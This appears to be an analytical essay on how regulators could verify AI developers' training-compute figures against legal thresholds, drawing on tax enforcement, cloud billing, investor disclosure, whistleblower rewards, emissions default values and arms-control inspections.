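In Denmark, employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority and banks report the interest they pay, while self-employed people mostly report their own earnings. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with over 40,000 people who had filed income tax returns. Tax inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, people chosen at random from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

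The inspectors found almost no evasion on income that someone else had also reported. The 2010 working-paper version, also called *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives evasion rates of 0.3% for that income and 37% for income reported only by the taxpayer. Income that someone else had also reported made up 95% of the total, so people evaded tax on only about 2% of all income.

Nobody assigned people to one kind of income at random, so wage earners might be more honest than the self-employed. NBER's summary of the study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, reports that the researchers think the records matter more than morals. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, which suggests that they had been hiding it because they expected to get away with it. The letters had no effect on income reported by employers and banks, which needed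 almost no correction.

An employer also has its own reason to report wages in full, because it can deduct wages from its taxable profit. Understating a worker's pay would lower the worker's tax but raise the employer's.

### Ecuador's firms and their new costs

Ecuador's tax authority began large-scale checks of this kind in 2011. A firm there has to list its purchases from each supplier to deduct them from its value-added tax. The buyer therefore has a reason to list everything, while the supplier would save tax by leaving sales out. The authority could add up the purchases all buyers had listed from a supplier, supplement them with credit card, customs and bank data, and compare the result with the sales the supplier had declared.

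*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that, among about 88,500 firms, 24% of tax returns declared less revenue than the other records showed. In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct old returns. The sales had taken place long before, so the notices could change only what firms reported.

Only 10–20% of the firms filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms simply didn't respond, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them.

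The first notices told firms only that their reported revenue was too low. Firms that corrected their returns raised reported revenue by 36 cents for every dollar of the gap. Later notices gave the authority's figure, and firms that corrected their returns raised reported revenue by 93 cents per dollar, with 36% of them matching the figure exactly. The two kinds of notice covered different tax years, so this was not a controlled comparison. But the exact matches suggest that many firms admitted only what the authority could already prove.

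Those firms also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The tax is on profit, so the authority collected very little. In a sample notice, the authority put a firm's revenue at $255,300, which was $64,800 more than the $190,500 the firm had declared. At the average rates, such a firm would report about $60,300 more in revenue and $57,900 more in costs, leaving $2,400 of extra profit. Firms in Ecuador must give 15% of profit to their employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the authority would collect about $500. If the whole gap had been profit, the tax would have been almost $13,800.

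Some of the new costs may have been real, because firms sometimes left out both sales and costs to look smaller. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest corrections explain most of them. Of the firms that received notices, 28% had originally declared no revenue, and the most common new cost was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check.

### What a cloud bill can prove

A cloud company wants to charge for every hour its chips run, and its customer doesn't want to pay for hours it never used. Neither is thinking about compute thresholds when it checks the bill, so the hours billed should be reliable.

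In the earlier example, an AI company ran 25,000 chips for 123 days, or 73.8 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $148 million. The developer had to leave out about 6% of its training to get below California's threshold and save $2 million a year. A cloud company that left the same hours off its bill would lose nearly $9 million.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 technical ways to monitor or control AI chips and rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now. Cloud companies already record chip type, chip-hours, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Yet Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

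| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller's invoice | How many chips a company bought, and when | Whether and how long they ran |
| Cloud bill | Which chips a customer rented, and for how long | What the customer used them for |
| Cloud usage log | Power use and network traffic as well | Which model the work was for |
| Developer's own log | The code and data behind each job | Whether the log is complete |

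The developer in the example could admit to using all 73.8 million chip-hours, but attribute 66.6 million to training the model and the other 7.2 million to unrelated research. "Unrelated research" would then serve the same purpose as "Other Administrative Costs" did in Ecuador. The cloud company's bill would be the same whether or not the developer's breakdown was true.

Software can identify some kinds of computing work from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but it only had to distinguish training from other computing. An AI company's cluster may be training several models and running hundreds of experiments, all of which would count as AI training.

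Chip-hours are easier to check than Ecuador's costs in one respect, because they have to add up. A firm could invent an expense without reducing any other on its return. A developer that moves 7.2 million chip-hours out of one model's total has to name other work that used them, and an auditor can ask to see the code and the results of that work.

Scientists advising the United Nations are more optimistic about what regulators can check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists both the amount of compute and its allocation between training and running models as verifiable today or in the near future. The methods it considers go beyond invoices and include audits by people with access to the company. It also describes a system where developers notify their government before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies check that they have done so before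 supplying the chips. This would catch a developer that had told nobody about a large training run, but it would be less useful against one that said, sincerely or not, that it expected to finish 3% below the threshold.

Danish employers report wages because the law requires it, and cloud companies would probably need a legal duty to report too. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, included similar rules for cloud companies that hosted very large clusters. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is practical, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be. A report of a cluster's size would also give less information than a statement of each customer's chip-hours.

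### Companies that own their chips, and sellers with shares

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by the research group Epoch AI. They rent chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips, and no outside company bills them for the hours those chips run.

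An invoice for chips is much weaker evidence than a bill for their use. At the speed in the earlier example, a company with 100,000 chips could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The chip seller could confirm that the company had bought enough chips to do this, but not how it had used them. Over three years, the company could have used them for one enormous model, forty small ones or an advertising system. Google also designs its own AI chips, so its supplier's invoice covers only parts and manufacturing.

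Renting from several companies causes a different problem, because each supplier sees only its own part of the total. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, an article on technology critic Ed Zitron's website Where's Your Ed At, reports from a source with knowledge of the billing that Anthropic spent $1.35 billion with Amazon's cloud business in 2024. If all of that had gone on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would have paid for about nine training runs the size of the one in the example. Amazon's bill doesn't show whether Anthropic did any such runs, or what it was doing on Google's chips at the time. A regulator would have to add up the bills from every supplier.

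Some suppliers also own part of their customer. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, also has money at risk because it is financially backing a $63 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

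A supplier that owns shares in its customer still wants the customer to pay the full bill, and it has to keep honest accounts for its own investors and the tax authorities. Owning the shares is therefore unlikely to lead it to falsify invoices, but it might make the supplier less willing to tell a regulator that the customer's compute report looks wrong.

Even then, a cloud company's contract with a developer probably influences it more than its shares in the developer do. If Amazon owned a tenth of a developer that saved $2 million a year by understating its compute, Amazon's part of the saving would be $200,000. Its agreement with Anthropic is worth an average of $10 billion a year. A supplier that owned no shares would have almost as much reason to stay quiet about understated compute, and this is a good argument for a law requiring suppliers to report.

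### What Anthropic has told investors

Investors want to know how much an AI developer spends on compute because it is often the developer's largest expense. Until recently, outsiders mostly had to rely on leaks. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* took its early figures for Anthropic from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it could use the documents they published before selling shares to the public.

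On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before it can sell shares to the American public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went on research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went on serving customers. The company also had contracts for about $800 billion of AI chips and computing.

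Anthropic's compute spending then rose quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Dina, compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year.

These figures help in judging a company's finances but are far too broad to check one model's training compute. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed used above, $10 billion would buy 7.2 × 10²⁷ operations in a single quarter, or 72 times California's threshold. Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations. The spending is consistent with that statement, but it would be equally consistent if several of those models had gone over, because the money also pays for experiments, serving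 customers and the company's other uses of chips.

Investors also put pressure on how a company divides its compute bill between research and serving customers. They want to see that each sale brings in more than it costs, and a company could make its sales look more profitable by counting some of the cost of serving customers as research. Downing observes that Claude covers what it costs to serve, but this depends on how Anthropic divided its bill. A developer near a compute threshold has the opposite incentive, because it would prefer to report less training.

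Investors and regulators are only a limited check on each other. A company that exaggerated its research spending to investors would find it harder to tell a regulator that it had done little training. But research also includes failed experiments and work on other models, so the company could count the same 7.2 million chip-hours as research in its accounts and leave them out of a particular model's total without contradicting itself.

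The accounts are less informative for Google and Meta. Both are listed companies, but their spending on data centres also supports search, advertising and social media, and Google's supports its cloud customers too.

### Liability for a false figure

Anthropic made its filing under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of the Act lets people who buy the shares sue if the registration statement contained a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show they investigated properly.

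Investors can recover losses from a fall in the share price unless the company proves that something else caused the fall. For a company the size of Anthropic, these losses could reach billions of dollars, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Wilfully making a false statement in the filing is also a crime. For reports published after the shares start trading, investors generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which is harder.

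This would be a powerful deterrent if a compute total appeared in the filing and investors cared about it. The disputed 6% of training in the example would cost about $9 million, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. An error of that size in the accounts would probably not be material. Investors would have a better case if the company had falsely told them it was following California's law and its shares fell after the truth came out.

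Investors who already own a company's shares may prefer not to know about an error in its compute report, since exposing it would reduce the value of their shares. Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, have the opposite interest and sometimes spend heavily on investigating companies. They come closer than anyone else in the market to being a party that wants errors exposed. But they can't see training logs either, and a possible $1 million fine would hardly move the share price of a company with billions in revenue. A short seller would need evidence of wider dishonesty to profit from the investigation.

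### A published breakdown of compute

Anthropic has also started to publish how it divides its compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, proposes this as one of three measures the public can use to follow AI development, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

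Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July, and that research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

Companies are tempted to overstate their safety share, unlike their training total, because a high share makes them look more responsible. Sellers of carbon credits have a similar temptation to overstate. Much research could count as either safety or ordinary development. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Anthropic's 6% is low enough that the company doesn't seem to have stretched the category very far.

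Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to slow down, argues that companies should publish such breakdowns regularly and have outsiders check them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see went where the company claims and that there is no other compute they can't see. Suppliers' bills would help most with the second task. If the bills came to 100 million chip-hours and the company's log to 90 million, the company would have to explain the other 10 million.

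A week later Lifland's colleagues published a more detailed plan. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on what type of chip and with what code and data.
2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. They convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how much compute stood idle.
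3. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64% of compute goes on research that improves capabilities, 19% goes on serving customers and 7% stands idle. They think the basic version of this plan would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to misreport. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

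That is an estimate for a system nobody has built. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, they said they had published it quickly and were not very confident in any one detail. They mainly want to limit capabilities research to a share of each company's compute, such as 15%. If the 6% means a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using as much as 21%. An auditor could still tell that apart from the 64% in their example.

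Checking whether a model crossed a compute threshold requires much more precision. On the figures above, 6% of Anthropic's compute in one quarter would be about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for four models over California's threshold. An audit accurate enough to show that a company had slowed down could therefore still miss the entire training run that a regulator was looking for.

The auditors would also have to agree on what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They would rather class harmless work as capabilities research by mistake than let capabilities research pass as something else. Fine-tuning and synthetic data raise similar disputes under the threshold laws, although there the question is only whether the work went into a particular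 model.

Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers much more carefully themselves. This is plausible for directors who could be personally liable, and they might ask for records they would otherwise never see.

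The job logs could be more useful than the published percentages to a regulator enforcing a legal threshold. With the code and data behind each job, an auditor could trace the work that went into one model, add up its chip-hours, and then examine how heavily the chips were used. But the proposed log names a model only for jobs that run or monitor one, and the column is blank for research jobs, which include training. Companies would have to add the name of the model each job helped to train before anyone could easily compare that model's total with the threshold.

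## Rewards, rivals and default values: giving others a stake in accuracy

Cloud bills and job logs make a compute total easier to check, but someone still needs a reason to check it. Lawmakers could create one by paying staff for tips, letting rivals challenge each other's figures, or making developers worse off when they can't supply measurements. Governments that signed a treaty limiting AI training would already have a reason to check, because each would lose if another cheated.

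### Paying staff for tips

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf. The lawsuit stays secret while the Department of Justice decides whether to take it over. If it succeeds, the whistleblower usually gets 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. The government can recover three times its loss, so an employee who proves that a hospital billed the government for $10 million of treatment it never gave could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million.

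In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) examined whether such rewards matter. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading hundreds of news articles about each case to find out who first exposed it. They then set aside the cases that the companies had revealed themselves, which left 152.

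Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed about 15%, journalists 13%, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. Shareholders had a lot of money at risk but exposed only 3%. One reason, according to Dyck and colleagues, is that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while shareholders have to look for it. An engineer who sees a cluster's utilisation figures every day has the same advantage over an outside estimator.

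Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health companies get much of their income from the government, so their staff can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. The gap remained after accounting for heavier regulation in some industries and the number of management layers in each company. However, this is a comparison between industries, not an experiment, and employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample.

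Whistleblowers in three settled cases received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but such cases took five to ten years. Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said their employer then fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 brought more employees forward, although their data end only two years later.

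Auditors had even less reason to expose fraud. Half of those who did lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed in some other way. This supports Cynthia Giles's argument that carbon auditors fear losing work if they refuse to approve credits.

Rewards may also prevent fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, which concludes that state versions of the False Claims Act can help deter fraud.

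### What a tip about compute would be worth

California and the EU protect AI whistleblowers but don't pay them. California's SB 53 covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out the engineer who runs the chips. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, so the engineer would probably still have some protection, as in the EU.

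The False Claims Act would rarely apply, because a developer that understates its compute avoids regulatory duties without taking money from the government. A new law could instead pay whistleblowers a share of the fine, but the fines may be too small to motivate them. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. For an engineer with an even chance of receiving that, the expected reward would be $150,000, which is less than four months' pay at a salary of $500,000 a year.

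The EU's fines are larger. A €15 million fine would bring a reward of up to €4.5 million, but the Commission is unlikely to impose that much for a reported total that was 3% too low. A €500,000 fine would bring only €150,000. Legislators could set a minimum reward, funded by a levy on large developers, so that an engineer wouldn't have to guess the size of the fine.

Congress has come closer to paying for tips about a related problem, the smuggling of AI chips to countries such as China. The proposed *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines the government collects because of their information. Foreigners could claim the money too, which would help when smugglers move chips through other countries. *Issue Brief*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that the bill copies an SEC programme that helped bring in more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

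The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 a month earlier (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). The full House has apparently not voted on it, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The committee also unanimously backed a separate bill to raise civil fines for export violations, which would make the rewards larger.

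Neither version would reward a tip about a false training total, but a law on compute reports could include the bill's safeguards against false accusations. An engineer might accuse a former employer out of spite, or exaggerate a small dispute over counting, hoping for a payment. According to whistleblower.law, a law firm site with an interest in such cases, critics also expect staff to bypass companies' internal procedures.

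Under the chip bill, anyone seeking a reward would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and could bar people who repeatedly filed reports that were not credible. Compliance staff would generally have to raise the problem inside the company and wait 120 days before they could claim a reward. These requirements would not apply if the company was obstructing an investigation or the conduct was likely to cause serious financial harm.

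The evidence on false claims is also fairly reassuring. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care, where rewards were available, than in other industries.

### DeepSeek's disputed chip-hours

In January 2025, rivals and investors had a strong reason to question the compute figure that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported for its V3 model, released a month earlier. According to the model's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million.

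American companies were spending far more, and investors began to wonder whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record for one company in one day. DeepSeek gained from a low number because it made the company look efficient. Nvidia's shareholders, and American AI companies whose spending now looked wasteful, would have gained if someone had proved the number too low. These opposing parties had far more at stake than the cost of complying with an AI law.

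Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips and couldn't discuss them because of American export controls. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, though of several types, and that it had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

Neither estimate contradicted the reported chip-hours. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and a company with 50,000 chips could have used the same number of chip-hours in 56 hours.

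Anthropic's Dario Amodei took a different view from Wang. He wrote that V3 fitted the existing trend of falling training costs and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. His account made Anthropic's spending look less wasteful without requiring DeepSeek's figure to be false. He also used the episode to argue for export controls. Rivals may have reason to examine a figure but differ in whether they want it to be wrong.

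| Claim | What outsiders could establish |
|---|---|
| V3 uses 37 billion active parameters | Confirmed, because DeepSeek published the model |
| It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens | Neither confirmed nor disproved |
| Training took 2.788 million chip-hours | Plausible, but not confirmed |
| The model cost $5.6 million | True at best of the final training, not of all the research behind it |

The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's pre-training, about a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for that stage, so its chips would have averaged 35% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, or 17% of their peak at the 8-bit precision it used for much of the work. If DeepSeek had used three times as many chip-hours, the 16-bit figure would have been 12%, surprisingly low for such skilled engineers. But DeepSeek could also have understated the number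 of training tokens, which nobody outside the company could count.

The dispute did correct one common mistake, which was to take $5.6 million as the full cost of developing the model. Critics soon pointed out that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report had acknowledged. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in Nature on R1, a model it had built from V3. The company put the additional training cost at $294,000 and acknowledged for the first time that it also owned Nvidia A100 chips, which it had used in preparatory work.

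### Letting rivals ask for a check

DeepSeek's critics had published figures to dispute and a great deal of money at stake, while a rival of a developer near a compute threshold usually has neither. If a successful complaint would bring the rival $100,000 in extra business, and the rival thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the complaint is worth $10,000 to it, which might not cover a lawyer's fees. A share of any fine would give the rival more to gain, and requiring developers to publish whether each model is above or below the threshold would give it a claim to dispute.

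A rival would also need a way to get the logs checked without seeing them. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body in the United States, does something similar for advertising disputes. When a company challenges a competitor's claims, the competitor has to supply evidence for them. The competitor may show trade secrets to the Division alone, as long as it gives the challenger a summary. Participation is voluntary, but if a company refuses, the Division can refer it to the government.

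A compute regulator could work the same way. A rival would explain its suspicion, an independent auditor would read the logs, and the rival would learn only whether the model was above the threshold. To discourage companies from using complaints to harass smaller competitors, the regulator could charge a deposit and return it if the complaint was reasonable.

Companies might still choose not to challenge each other's reports. If three developers all count leniently, none of them will want to start a round of audits. Such tacit agreement is easiest when there are few companies and each expects a complaint to provoke another in return. A company at ten times the threshold is harder to deter from complaining, because it already has the duties that apply above the threshold, and a dispute over a few per cent of its count wouldn't change that. It would also like its smaller competitors to bear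 the same costs.

### Making missing measurements expensive

Developers themselves would want to supply better data if regulators assumed a high figure whenever data were missing. The United States has used this approach since the 1990s in its programme to limit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Power plants must hand in an allowance for each ton they emit, and instruments in their chimneys measure the gas continuously. When an instrument fails, the plant must report a substitute value for the missing data.

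The substitute gets harsher as the plant's record gets worse. In the table, "recent" means the last 720 hours of valid readings.

| Share of hours with valid readings | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90–95% | Average of the hours before and after | That average or the 95th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
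| 80–90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

A gap counts as short if it lasts up to 24 hours in the first row and up to 8 in the second. Suppose a plant normally emits 500 parts per million but could emit 2,000. If its instruments work less than 80% of the time, each missing hour is counted at 2,000, four times the normal level, and the plant has to pay for the extra allowances. It therefore can't save money by breaking an instrument on a day when emissions are high. In the programme's early years, the Environmental Protection Agency found that a typical plant's instruments were working well over 95% of the time. The substitute values don't fully explain this, because the law also required plants to maintain their instruments.

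Plants must regularly test their instruments against a separate measurement. If an instrument reads systematically low, the plant must adjust its figures upwards, but it gets no reduction if the instrument reads high.

The EU's carbon border charge, which applies to imports from 2026, makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from producing them. An importer without verified data from the factory must generally use a default value for the whole product, which is the average for the exporting country plus a mark-up. For most goods, the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

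Suppose a country's steel averages 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, so the default from 2028, with a 30% mark-up, is 2.6. Once the charge applies to all of a product's emissions, a factory that emits 1.8 would save €60 per tonne of steel by supplying verified data, assuming a carbon price of €75 a tonne. A factory that emits 3 would prefer to use the default. An average plus a mark-up therefore still protects the worst producers, while a default near the highest possible value would not.

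### A default for compute

The chips' peak speed sets a natural maximum for compute. In the EU example, 10,000 chips ran for 30 days. If the developer could prove only those two facts, the regulator could assume that the chips ran at full speed throughout.

| What the developer can prove | Total the regulator counts (FLOP) | Against 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and dates only | 2.56 × 10²⁵ | Above |
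| 40% utilisation | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 38% utilisation | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |

Verified measurements would cut the 40% developer's total by 60%. Under a single threshold, the developer would gain nothing, because both totals are above the threshold. It would gain from a rule based on the size of the total, such as a supervision fee of €100,000 for every 10²⁵ FLOP, which would fall from €256,000 to €103,000.

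The developer at 38% has a much stronger reason to supply measurements, because they would free it from the heaviest duties. But the developer at 40% would have a reason to claim 38%. A default value discourages developers from withholding data but not from falsifying it, so an auditor would still have to examine the raw logs. In the EU's carbon scheme, too, a verifier checks the factory's figures, and the factory pays the verifier.

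The regulator could borrow the American rule about instruments that read low and count every estimate at the top of its margin of error. With the EU's 30% margin, an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ would count as 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. A developer with the same estimate that could measure its utilisation to within 2% would stay below the threshold, so it would have a reason to pay for precise measurement.

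The default would also have to assume the fastest arithmetic the chips can do. At 8-bit precision, the 10,000 chips could perform 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a default using the 16-bit speed would be too low for some developers. A similar rule could cover the "unrelated research" that a developer might use to hide training. Any chip-hours the developer couldn't account for with code and results would count towards the largest model it trained in that period.

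Small developers may find it costly to keep such records, but a default that assumes full speed also shows which of them don't need to. Even at peak 16-bit speed, an H100 needs 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. At peak 8-bit speed, the limit is 1.4 million hours, or $2.8 million. A developer whose cloud bills showed fewer hours than the limit would not need to provide any other evidence.

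DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million chip-hours would be just under the 16-bit limit but well over the 8-bit one, so DeepSeek would have to provide measurements. If its report is accurate, V3 is so far below 10²⁵ that rough measurements would be enough. The border charge similarly exempts small importers, those that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year.

Neither California nor the EU uses such a default. The default would apply the scepticism of Milgrom and Roberts's buyer without requiring officials to suspect any particular company. It would apply only to companies with enough chip-hours to pass the threshold, so it would not treat every company that fails to report as a large developer. The regulator would still need sales or rental records to find companies that hid their chips.

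### Governments that would lose if another cheated

If the United States and China each agreed not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, each would have reason to doubt the other's reports. Suppose a Chinese developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and reported 9 × 10²⁵. China's government might be happy to accept the figure, but the American government would want to disprove it. If an American developer cheated, the governments' positions would be reversed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

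The parties to a treaty don't always have opposing interests. Governments that bought credits under Joint Implementation barely assessed the projects, because false credits did them no harm. A limit on AI training would be closer to a nuclear arms treaty, in which each side fears what the other might build.

Under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, each country told the other how many warheads its missiles carried. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and on some of them inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, which shows that a government may badly want a check and be unable to insist on one.

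Inspectors of AI training would have to confirm what the declared chips were doing and check that there were no undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that no chips could be removed unnoticed. They would rule out sites that couldn't support a large training run. The other sites would keep a register of their work and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run.

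This gets harder as countries acquire more chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs at least 28 million chip-hours on H100s at peak 16-bit speed. A country with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of them to rule out a hidden run of this size. With a million chips, the share rises to 99.7%. Developers can also spread one run over many sites, so even a data centre with 5,000 chips might matter.

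Inspectors could test the register by repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that both countries trusted. Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order". They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and very slow external ones, which would let it send answers to customers but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

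Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent methods of checking. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These need much more research before they could resist a determined government. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying. Governments could start on these with little preparation, but success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

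Governments will worry that inspectors might steal their models or learn about military projects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that even the location of chips could reveal strategic information. It suggests running sensitive checks in data centres that the parties build and guard together. Another option is a chip feature called confidential computing, which lets both sides run a program they have agreed on and see only its result. Like the covers on the warheads, this would reveal a number without revealing the design, but the Board doubts that it would withstand every attack by a state. Some experts the Board cites think special verification hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

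Two governments that were both cheating might also tacitly agree not to demand inspections, since each demand would invite one in return. Other countries in the treaty could still demand inspections, especially if they had no large AI projects to hide. Intelligence agencies would also make the bargain less safe, because a government can spy on another country's data centres without opening its own to inspectors.
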